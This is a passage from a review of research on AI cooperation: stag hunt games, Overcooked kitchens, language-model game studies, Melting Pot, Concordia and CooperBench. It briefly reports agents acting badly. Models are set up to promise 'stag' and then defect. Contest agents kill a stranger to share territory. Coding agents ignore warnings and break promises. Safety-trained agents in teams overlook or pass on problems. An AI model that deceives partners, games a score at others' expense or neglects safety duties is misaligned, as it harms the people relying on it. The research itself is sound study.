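The gap between how participants rated their partners and how often the agents used handovers is widest in the study by Biswas and colleagues. After each game, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work together. The average in Counter Circuit was 3.33, slightly but significantly above the neutral value of 3 (p = .003), although the agents had left most of the offered handovers unused. Participants gave a similar average, 3.31, when asked whether the partner had tried to work with them. The test assumes that the 169 ratings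 are independent, but they came from only a few dozen people, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests.

Biswas and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on people's impressions. But handovers could equally be the unreliable measure, since participants may have noticed help that handovers don't count, such as an agent moving out of their way or taking the job they had left. The paper compares the average ratings with the neutral value, which cannot show which explanation is right. A better test would compare each game's ratings with the number of handovers in that game and with how often the agent gave way.

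## What do language models do in these games?

Language models readily hunt the stag in some versions of Stag Hunt and avoid it in others, and a change in the prompt can be enough to change their choice. They still perform poorly in Overcooked-style kitchens. In *DuoCook*, the best of five models completed 35% of orders while controlling both players.

Unlike the agents described so far, which learn what a stag is worth over many rounds, a language model is given the payoffs in its prompt and answers straight away. Its network does not change during the game, so it can adapt to a partner only by using the record of earlier rounds. Its training data almost certainly included discussions of both games, so a prompt that mentions a stag may lead it to draw on the textbook discussion as well as the payoffs.

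This removes the exploration problem that kept agents on a grid from learning to hunt. It also means experimenters have to check whether a model is responding to the payoffs or to the words around them.

### A comparison of 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, two of which are stag hunts. In one, the payoff is 4 for a joint hunt, 3 for taking the hare if the partner hunts, 2 for taking it if the partner doesn't, and 0 for hunting alone, so the threshold belief p* is 2/3. In the other, the payoffs for the same outcomes are 5, 4, 3 and 0, which raises p* to 3/4. The hare is risk-dominant in both games because p* is above 1/2.

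The study's best-known cooperation rates range from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These rates come from ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and do not include the stag hunt.

Affonso puts the stag hunt among six coordination games and scores it by how often the two players make the same choice, so two players who take the hare in every round get a perfect score. The six games even include matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. All 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, but the scores don't show how often any of them hunted the stag. Nine of the models, including the strongest, played only against simple programs, such as one that always picks the same option. If the program always takes the hare, a model scores best by taking the hare too, so the score mainly rewards following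 the partner.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, use a more informative score, which rates the players' payoffs on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest, so two hare hunters score lower than two stag hunters. However, the benchmark pairs each model with copies of itself, so it cannot show how a model would do with an unfamiliar partner.

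The prisoner's dilemma figures are more useful for judging whether an agent will accept a lower payoff in order to cooperate. The models knew that most games would last ten rounds. A selfish player may have a reason to cooperate early on but not in the last round, as in the repeated game that Skyrms describes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro behaved like that player across the ten cooperation games, cooperating 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in round nine and 57% in round ten.

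Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that they may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. Each of these two models also played only 60 to 70 games, all against fixed programs.

Rates changed greatly between versions, so a finding about one model is a poor guide to its successor. They fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but were back up to 48.4% for the larger GPT-5.4. They rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

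### Telling a model that its partner is similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage "similar" to theirs, from 0% to 100%. Five models played a stag hunt with payoffs of 5 for hunting the stag together, 0 for hunting the stag alone and 3 for hunting a hare regardless of the other agent's choice, which gives a p* of 3/5. The researchers collected ten answers for each decision.

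The models hunted the stag at high rates when they had no score, but less often when the score was low. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted the stag less often at any score below 80% than with no score, though always at least half the time. GPT-5.4 mini's rate went both up and down as the score rose, and the researchers could not explain why.

Whether a low score justifies avoiding the stag depends on what the score means. Suppose a score of s is the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the model. Hunting the stag then has an average payoff of 5s and hunting the hare has a payoff of 3, so a model should hunt the stag only if s is above 3/5.

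Kundu and colleagues interpret the score differently in their formal model, where s is the probability that the partner would join the agent in a change of plan. Otherwise, the partner keeps to the original plan. If both plan to take the hare, switching to the stag yields 5s on average, which is better than the hare's 3 when s is above 3/5. If both plan to hunt the stag, switching to the hare yields 3 instead of 5 whatever the score. A high score can therefore move a pair from the hare to the stag, but a low score gives two stag hunters no reason to switch. The models that gave up the stag at low scores were not following this theory. They may have assumed that a dissimilar partner would do the opposite, or taken the low score as a general warning.

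The same study found that wording can matter a lot, although it tested this only in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, six of nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. The researchers then reworded the statement, so that "70% similar" became "30% different". With the new wording, Google's Gemma 4 cooperated only when the difference was 0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed its behaviour.

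In another test, the prompt described the score as a comparison of two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls, which has no bearing on how either agent decides. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma mostly ignored the score, but at a score of 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. When a model's choice to cooperate depends on a meaningless number, that choice is weak evidence that the model has a sensible belief about its partner.

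The prompts also told every model to maximize its own points. When a second model searched the written reasoning for motives, it found concern for the player's own payoff in almost all of it and concern for the total payoff in hardly any. These motives put the models closest to the selfish but confident agent A in the earlier example. But they match the instructions, so they don't show what the models would do if nobody gave them a goal.

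### Broken promises in a group of four

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou had four models play a stag hunt for five rounds. Before each round, every player sent the others one word. Each player got 10 if all four hunted the stag and 3 for taking the hare. A stag hunter got nothing if anyone took the hare.

Hunting the stag is worthwhile if the chance that all three partners hunt it is at least 3/10. If they decide independently, each must hunt it with a probability of about 0.67, since 0.67³ is roughly 0.30. Aumann's argument against promises does not apply here, because the hare is worth 3 whatever the others do.

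El Mir and colleagues build on earlier work that found no cooperation in this game without messages and 96.7% cooperation with them. They made some players unreliable by having them always announce "stag" but then take the hare, either every time or half the time. The table shows how often the other players hunted the stag in the main group, which consisted of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

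| Unreliable players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, always takes the hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always take the hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, takes the hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

One player who always takes the hare makes a successful hunt impossible, so the interesting result is how the others reacted. Trying again after one broken promise can be reasonable. If the other two partners are certain to hunt, hunting is the better choice as long as the deceiver has at least a 30% chance of keeping the next promise. Hunting is much harder to justify after four broken promises, yet 38% of choices in the last round were still for the stag. The Qwen and Llama models usually kept trying and scored 0.45 points per round, while the Mixtral and DeepSeek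 models usually gave up for good and scored 2.42.

With a partner who deceived them only half the time, the models made the opposite mistake. The three reliable players would have averaged 5 points per round if they had always hunted. Taking the hare was the better choice for a player who thought each of the other two was less than about 77% likely to hunt, and after the first round they hunted only about half the time. They averaged 2.37 points, less than the 3 they would have earned by taking the hare in every round.

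El Mir and colleagues describe giving up and persisting as stable traits of each model family. GPT-4o's results cast doubt on this. The model gave up permanently in all 27 trials in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six. Part of this difference could come from how the trials were counted, because the first count includes games in which the model took the hare from the start and the second may not. Five of the six models in the study date from 2024, so newer ones may react differently.

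The same researchers hid some of the messages. In one arrangement, the players formed a ring and saw messages only from their two neighbors. When the prompt told them about this limit, all four hunted together in 5% of rounds. When the same messages were hidden but the prompt did not mention it, all four hunted together in every round.

The paper concludes that joint hunting falls because players know some messages are hidden, not because they lack the information in them. That is plausible, because a player who doesn't know that a message is missing has nothing to worry about. But the prompt that didn't mention the hidden messages also left out the number of players. This seems to matter, because the rate of joint hunting rose from 70% to 100% between the two prompts even when everyone could see every message.

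### Names, labels and the order of options

A model may prefer an option because of its name or because it is listed first. Affonso guards against this by replacing the names with pairs of letters such as J and F, drawing a new pair for each game and shuffling the order of the options. This should even out any bias over many games, but it does not measure the bias. Each of the nine strongest models played only one game against each program, so the pair of letters used could affect an individual result.

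In the prisoner's dilemma that Kundu and colleagues print, the cooperative option is always called A0 and listed first. A general bias toward the first option would raise cooperation at every similarity score, so it cannot explain why cooperation increased with the score. The bias also cannot have been strong in most of these models, since they almost always defected when the prompt did not mention similarity. El Mir and colleagues named the actions "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare", which makes the game easy for a model to recognize.

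Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, wanted to know whether language models could stand in for people in a game with two hunters, a stag and two hares on a five-by-five grid. Their prompt began by telling the model that it was playing a stag hunt. The model read each hunter's distance from the stag and from the nearest hare, then named a target.

The payoffs printed in the paper do not describe a stag hunt. Two stag hunters get 5 each and two hare hunters get 1 each, but if the players choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 0. Hunting the stag is better if the partner also hunts it and no worse if the partner doesn't, so p* is zero and doing so carries no risk. Two entries are probably swapped. With the usual order, p* would be 1/5, which still makes the stag attractive.

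Instead of these payoffs, the models' prompt gave only 5 points for hunting the stag together and 1 for a hare. The models had to infer the payoff for hunting the stag alone, perhaps from descriptions of the game in their training data. Adding "You are risk averse" to the paper's sample prompt changed the answer from stag to hare, with the distances and points unchanged.

The larger models agreed well with two expert judges. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60 and Mixtral 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thirty people who had faced the same 15 grids scored 0.07. Justus and Baber take the models' agreement with experts as support for using them as stand-ins, but a stand-in for ordinary players should choose as those players do. An agent trained with a partner that plays like an expert would be unprepared for the people it is meant to meet,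 much as agents trained by self-play are in Overcooked.

### One model, two cooks

*DuoCook* tests models in 20 three-dimensional kitchens based on maps from the video game. The model receives a picture of the kitchen from above with a labelled grid, and chooses an action and a square, such as chopping at a particular board. The game engine handles the walking and pauses while the model chooses. Four orders arrive in each game. The table also includes a simple program that is given the exact location of everything.

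| Controller | Orders completed | Valid commands | Kitchens with a correct delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 84.7% | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.8% | 75.6% | 16 |
| Program | 21.3% | – | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.5% | 55.1% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.8% | 70.6% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.5% | 49.7% | 6 |

No model completed all four orders in any game, and 47 of these 100 games ended without a correct delivery. The models failed partly because they misread the picture, since up to half of a model's commands named a wrong square or an impossible action. They must have had other problems too, because Claude Opus 5 gave more valid commands than Qwen but completed fewer orders. Each model played each kitchen only once under these conditions, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

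In three kitchens, the cooks work in separate areas and must pass things across a counter. GPT-6 Astra completed 7 of the 12 orders there, a better rate than its average, while the program completed one. The program is a weak comparison because it passes things only as a last resort. Still, the result shows that a language model can plan the necessary handovers.

Whenever a cook finishes a task, the benchmark asks the model for that cook's next action and tells it what the other cook is doing and which square that cook is using. The same model chose the other cook's task, and it has the same habits in both roles. If it always fills the left-hand pot first, both cooks do so, and the habit never causes a misunderstanding. The benchmark therefore does not show that the model can work out what a partner is going to do. A person might fill the other pot without announcing it, and the model would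 have to infer this from the person's movements.

*DuoCook* already collects each cook's actions separately, so a researcher could give the second cook to a different model and remove the description of its current task. These models often fail even when paired with a copy of themselves, so a low score alone wouldn't show whether the new partner caused the failure. The score with two copies would serve as a baseline, as self-play scores do for reinforcement learning agents. Testing with people would take more work, since the kitchen could no longer pause while the model chooses its next action.

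The benchmark also tested a shorter prompt, cut from about 3,600 words to 440, that left out the advice on strategy, the descriptions of equipment and the information about the other cook. With this prompt, GPT-6 Astra completed 21 orders instead of 31 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 3 instead of 10, but neither drop was statistically reliable. The other three models' results hardly changed. Giving the cooks a shared notebook had no consistent effect.

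Collab-Overcooked, a 2025 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, comes closer to testing two partners. According to *DuoCook*, it divides the resources between the agents, gives them different knowledge and lets them communicate, and it evaluates how they work together as well as the result. Each agent has to find out what its partner knows and ask for what it lacks. This resembles the OvercookedV2 layouts where only one cook can see the recipe, except that language models can explain the recipe in words instead of inventing a signal.

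### Where the cooperation comes from

In the stag hunt, an agent can start out hunting stag without having learned to do so in the game. When language models in the four-player game could exchange a single word, 98% of their first choices were for the stag. This initial preference came from their earlier training and the prompt.

It is hard to tell which part of that training matters. A model might hunt the stag because its training text described hunting together as the best choice, because its developer rewarded helpful behavior, or because it calculated the expected payoffs. Affonso attributes the differences between companies' models mainly to how the companies train them to behave well, but has no experiment that isolates this cause.

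Varying the payoffs and the story separately would help show which one a model is responding to. Kundu and colleagues and El Mir and colleagues each used one set of stag hunt payoffs, and Affonso used two without reporting how often models hunted in either. An experimenter could give language models the wider range of games that Dal Bó and colleagues gave students, once with neutral letters and once with the stag and the hare. A model that responds to the payoffs should hunt less as p* rises in both versions. If it does so with letters but keeps hunting when the prompt mentions a stag, it is probably recalling the story. A stricter test would keep the hunting story but use the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, where a model told to maximize its own points in a single round should never pick the stag.

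## Does success in these games carry over to new settings and open-ended work with people?

An agent that cooks well in one Overcooked kitchen usually cannot cook in another unless it has trained in many. Agents trained in many kitchens can cope with new ones and with new partners, including people, at least when the new kitchens resemble those from training. In mixed-motive contests and shared programming work, agents often fail to cooperate. Those tests used different agents from the ones that cook well, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a high Overcooked score predicts.

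### Training in many kitchens

Fictitious Co-Play and similar methods vary an agent's training partners but keep it in one kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead train an agent only with a copy of itself but vary the kitchen, a method they call Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). A program takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the onions, dishes, pots and serving areas at random, and rotates the result. It can produce about 10^17 kitchens where soup can be made. The researchers left the five standard layouts out of training.

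Training in varied kitchens can help an agent work with new partners because it makes arbitrary habits less useful. Two cooks can agree that one of them always takes the top pot, but many generated kitchens have no top pot. An agent that has to cook in all of them does better with a rule such as using the nearest pot that has room, which also makes sense to a new partner.

Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a small game where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must stand on different green squares. They earn 3 points for each step there and lose 1 point for every step of the game. Over 100 steps, a pair that walks for three steps and then stays put earns 97 × 2 − 3 = 191 of a possible 200 points, a score of 0.955. CEC agents with unfamiliar partners averaged 0.931 in an arrangement they had never trained on. Agents trained on that arrangement by self-play or Fictitious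 Co-Play did significantly worse.

In Overcooked, agents trained for 3 billion steps under every method. CEC agents had higher cross-play scores on the five standard layouts than agents trained on those layouts. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained in one kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, which uses partly random partners, scored zero.

Those zeros are weak evidence about teamwork. A network trained on only one layout may have learned to walk to the third square from the left and press "interact", so it cannot find the pot when the pot moves. Such an agent would fail even with a perfect partner. The result therefore shows how narrow its cooking skill is, but not how well it would cooperate if it could cook.

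Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than E3T agents. Unlike the CEC agents, both had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. People still rated CEC agents as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T agents, and collided least with CEC agents. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents learn a general habit of keeping out of the way because it helps in most kitchens, even if it sometimes lowers their score slightly.

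Some CEC agents also received another 100 million steps of training in a single standard layout. This raised their cross-play scores in that layout but lowered them in newly generated kitchens. Tuning an agent for a benchmark layout may therefore make it worse in other layouts.

### Varying the partner as well

CEC agents still pick up some arbitrary habits, as the foraging task with two goals showed. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* addresses this with Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP). CECP first builds a pool of partners as Fictitious Co-Play does, but from CEC agents, using three versions of each of six agents. It then trains a new agent with this pool across the same range of kitchens.

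Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. CECP adds a second task, in which the network must predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, given its own action. The next state also depends on what the partner does, so the network can predict well only if it learns something about the partner. Cross-play scores fell when the researchers removed this task.

The trained agent appears to use what it learns. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion, the top pot has two onions and the right-hand pot has one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the closer, right-hand pot and leaves the partner to finish filling the pots. With a partner from early in training, it walks to the top pot and completes that soup itself. This is a small example of adjusting to a partner's skill, one mark of human-like cooperation.

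In the human study, each of the 73 participants played six games of 200 steps in one of two kitchens, one game with each kind of agent. CECP had the highest score in both kitchens, even though four of the five other agents had trained in the test kitchen itself. Participants also rated CECP the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

The study did not include E3T, the one method that had scored higher than CEC with people, so it cannot show whether CECP would beat E3T. The two kitchens were again Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. CECP had never trained in either, but it had trained in many kitchens with the same walls.

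### How new is a new kitchen?

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, object that training on variations of the test layouts makes the test too easy. In their benchmark, the training program generates kitchens from scratch, without access to the standard layouts. They compared four ways of generating them. The simplest places walls and objects at random. The most successful, called PAIRED, trains a second network to design kitchens where the cooking agent performs well below what is possible.

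None of these methods worked well. The best PAIRED agents averaged 13 points per game on the five standard layouts, less than one soup is worth, while agents that had trained on those layouts averaged 217. The PAIRED agents delivered two or more soups in only 15% of games. They delivered some soup in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages but failed in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

These scores come from agents playing with copies of themselves, so new partners cannot explain the failure. The training kitchens caused much of it. About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible to cook in, and many others required long detours. The PAIRED designer tended to produce open, simple kitchens where the cooks seldom needed each other. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested PAIRED agents with unfamiliar partners, the agents often did only slightly better than a cook that moved at random.

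Ruhdorfer and colleagues later retrained CEC agents and tested them on 32 other kitchens, many of them mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of a simple square room. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games, while PAIRED agents averaged 20 points. They call this analysis preliminary, and a difference in set-up between the two studies could explain part of the drop in score. If the result holds, CEC agents have learned to cook only in kitchens with the five wall layouts they trained on, wherever the equipment is placed.

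You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, had more success without the standard walls. They generated 6,000 small kitchens and used a path-finding program to discard any that were impossible to cook in. The agent trained with earlier versions of itself, and training concentrated on the kitchen-partner combinations with the lowest scores.

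Choosing kitchens by low score can favor ones where the agent has no room to improve. Suppose an agent earns 40 points in a kitchen where the maximum is 40, and 100 in a kitchen where the maximum is 200. The first kitchen has the lower score, but the agent can improve only in the second. Methods such as PAIRED try to choose by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. In experiments by You and colleagues, choosing by low score nevertheless worked better. They argue that regret is a poor measure of coordination. Another possible reason is that nobody knows the best possible score in a new kitchen, so a program has to estimate it and may do so badly.

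Twenty people then played in five kitchens that the agents had never seen. The new method scored higher than three alternatives in four of them but not in the hardest. Players could work in separate areas in the easier kitchens but had to coordinate and avoid collisions in the harder ones, so the advantage disappeared where coordination mattered most. Some of the earlier success may have come from the agents learning to cook in new places, which can help a human partner even if the agent pays little attention to that person.

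### Strangers with interests of their own

In all these kitchens, the players share one reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a collection of small game worlds that also tests agents whose interests partly conflict. Agents train in a world and then meet strangers there. In the stag hunt scenarios, some strangers always hunt the stag and some always take the hare. Others hunt the stag until another player fails to cooperate, and then never hunt it again. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and Leibo, 2022) describes a larger version that includes the five standard Overcooked layouts and two bigger kitchens. In most of its scenarios, the agents' interests partly conflict.

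Melting Pot changes the partners but keeps the environment the same, much like ordinary cross-play. In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority and have to accommodate a few unfamiliar agents, while in others they are the minority and have to adapt to the unfamiliar agents' habits.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of these worlds. The contestants' agents played a prisoner's dilemma, cleaned a shared river, grew crops and divided territory; none of the worlds was a stag hunt or a kitchen. In the final round, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios they had not seen, and 8 teams beat the best earlier method.

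The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for its agents in each world instead of training them, and refined those rules by watching how they performed. This worked because the worlds stayed the same and their own rules were fairly easy to understand, but it would not help in a world the team had not studied.

The organizers wanted agents that pursue their goals in ways that also benefit others, but the contest score counted only what a team's own agents earned. Some teams with high scores left the strangers with very little. In one game, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. The score rewarded them for cooperating with each other. Overcooked cannot test whether agents gain at others' expense, because all players share the same reward.

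*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the results to find out which abilities the high scores reflected. The organizers had labelled each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it called for, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and the reanalysis used seven of these labels. For each entry, it estimated a number θ for each ability and a number ρ for how well the entry did when a scenario did not call for an ability. The predicted score is the product of seven factors, one per label. Each factor is θ if the scenario calls for that ability and ρ if it doesn't.

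Suppose one entry has ρ = 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.5, while another has ρ = 0.9 and a reciprocity of 0.7. Both have a predicted score of about 0.37 in a scenario that requires only reciprocity. In a scenario that requires none of the seven abilities, the first has a predicted score of 0.95^7, or about 0.70, and the second has 0.9^7, or about 0.48. The first entry would rank higher overall even though it is worse at reciprocating.

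In the actual results, higher-scoring entries did especially well in scenarios that called for none of the abilities, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The labels are crude, though, and the analysis used only labels associated with lower scores. The model also predicted new scores reasonably well for many entries, but the researchers seem to have held back individual scores instead of whole scenarios. If so, the model's data usually included other scores from the scenario it was predicting, which made the test easy.

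### A contest for language models

A follow-up contest used conversation instead of grid worlds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five settings, which a language model narrates and referees. In one, contestants on a reality show play stag hunts and other short games, with time to talk before each decision. In the others, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle, workers consider a strike, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

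Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the code around it. The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior.

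Several contestants reported that their agents did much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Like the Overcooked agents trained in a single kitchen, these agents may have fitted their practice settings too closely. Gemma 2 also sometimes lost track of the task or produced irrelevant text, so some low scores reflect weak language skills. The model dates from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

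### Shared work outside games

*CooperBench* (2026) tests cooperation on ordinary programming work. Two agents each add a feature to the same software, and the researchers chose features that could easily conflict. Each agent can edit its own copy of the code, run commands and send messages to the other. The benchmark then merges the two copies and tests the result. It has more than 650 tasks in four programming languages, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from the researchers' own university.

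Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time when they split the work of writing two features, about half as often as a single agent that wrote both. Much of the pairs' failure came from dividing the work, since the same models could often do all of it alone. The gap between pairs and single agents was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Letting agents send messages made almost no difference. In one exchange, an agent warned that its partner's plan would create a conflict if both added the same section. The partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the first agent's part, and went ahead. Other agents sent repetitive updates, left direct questions unanswered or failed to do what they had promised. Successful pairs sometimes divided the roles or the code, or negotiated, but few pairs did so.

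The result probably overstates how much agents generally lose by working together, because the researchers picked tasks with a high risk of conflict. A success rate also doesn't measure any time that two agents save. Both models came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better. Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, expects training that rewards coordination to help more than better prompts.

Working in a team can also make agents less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks. Every agent had been through safety training, but the teams acted less safely. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams checked for problems less often, and when they found one they were more likely to ignore it or pass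 it on.

Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably make teams safer. Teams acted more safely when one agent was the safety lead or when a coordinator published a safety specification. Clearly stating who had to act, or what the team had to do, was therefore more useful than extra discussion.

Both studies pair agents with other agents. A person who receives a bad plan from a coding agent can object, take over the work or stop using the agent, and any of these could make the joint result better or worse than that of two agents. The studies still help to judge the games, because they show which problems arise when agents must work out for themselves how to divide a task.

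### What the games leave out

Overcooked players know exactly what to produce, and the recipe and scoring formula define a good result. The coding agents also had clear instructions for their own features, but they had to work out how the two features should fit together. In the team safety study, each agent could finish its own part while a problem that no particular agent was responsible for went unresolved. An Overcooked agent gets no practice at noticing such problems, because everything that matters in the kitchen affects the score.

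The small number of actions also makes a partner easier to understand. An Overcooked player who holds an onion, faces a pot and presses "interact" can only mean to put the onion in. A programmer who edits a file might be fixing a mistake, preparing for a later change or taking over part of a partner's job. CooperBench attributes many failures to confusion between where an agent will edit and what the edit will do. Two agents can agree on which lines each will change and still produce code that doesn't work together.

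Most Overcooked studies allow no messages, and stag hunt experiments often allow only a single short one. That can be enough, because the players only have to settle whether to hunt. In the experiments by Cooper and colleagues, messages from both players led most pairs to hunt the stag. The coding agents could write as much as they liked but gained almost nothing from it. Keeping a promise about code takes many steps, rather than the single action needed to keep a promise to hunt, and the partner may not discover that the promise was broken until the merge. An agent that keeps its promises in a stag hunt may therefore still be unreliable over a long task.

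Short games don't show slow changes in how partners treat each other. Participants in the CECP study spent only 200 steps with each kind of agent, half the length of a standard game. The agent's estimate of its partner's skill became more accurate as the game went on, so it might do better in longer sessions. Longer sessions might also reveal problems, such as a person gradually leaving all the work to the agent or tiring of one of the agent's habits that was tolerable for one game.

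Finally, an Overcooked player cannot renegotiate the division of work or find another partner. In the human study by Jha and colleagues, people scored more with E3T but preferred CEC. If they could have chosen their partner, many might have picked CEC, and E3T's advantage would have mattered little. Concordia includes bargaining, and its agents did worse in scenarios that required negotiation. By contrast, the human stag hunters who could exclude unreliable partners did better than those who could not.

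### Why small games are still useful

A small game lets a researcher change one thing at a time. In the foraging task, the researchers varied the goals and the partners separately, and found that Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals moved. A single score would not have distinguished this failure from trouble with new partners. When two coding agents fail, by contrast, the cause could be a bad plan, an ignored message, a broken promise or bad code, and someone has to read the transcript to find out which.

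Small games also take little compute to repeat. The kitchen simulator that Jha and colleagues built runs up to 10 million training steps a minute on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 3 billion steps they gave each method take about five hours. They trained six agents per method and tested them in 100 new kitchens, so one lucky run or one convenient layout is unlikely to explain the result. In a stag hunt, a researcher can also calculate the exact belief at which an agent should start to hunt and check whether it does, which nobody can do for a decision like when to trust a colleague's code.

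Games are therefore well suited to comparing training methods and explaining why a method fails. The case for using them to predict behavior elsewhere is weaker, because that requires evidence that agents which do well in the game also do well in the other setting.

### Testing transfer directly

Evidence that success carries over would come from scoring the same agents in a game and in a different kind of shared task, then comparing the two rankings. The kitchen studies provide part of this evidence. In both the foraging task and the 100 new kitchens, CECP ranked first, CEC second and the single-setting methods last. But the researchers trained separate agents for the two tasks, so the matching rankings show that a training method can work in more than one task, not that a trained agent carries its cooperation from one task to another. Both tasks are also small grids with a shared reward.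 Tešić and colleagues leave open whether their method of measuring abilities in Melting Pot would work in other collections of tests.

An Overcooked policy trained by reinforcement learning can only choose among six actions, so it cannot attempt a programming task. Language models can attempt both Overcooked and programming tasks, so a researcher could test a dozen or more of them in the two-cook kitchens of *DuoCook*, with a different model controlling each cook, and then on the paired programming tasks of CooperBench.

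The researcher should measure how much each model's score drops when it shares the work with another model instead of doing all of it alone, once in the kitchen and once in the code. Comparing the raw scores would be misleading, because a stronger model is likely to do better at both whether or not it cooperates well. If the models whose scores drop least in the kitchen also drop least in the code, the kitchen measures something about cooperation that carries over.
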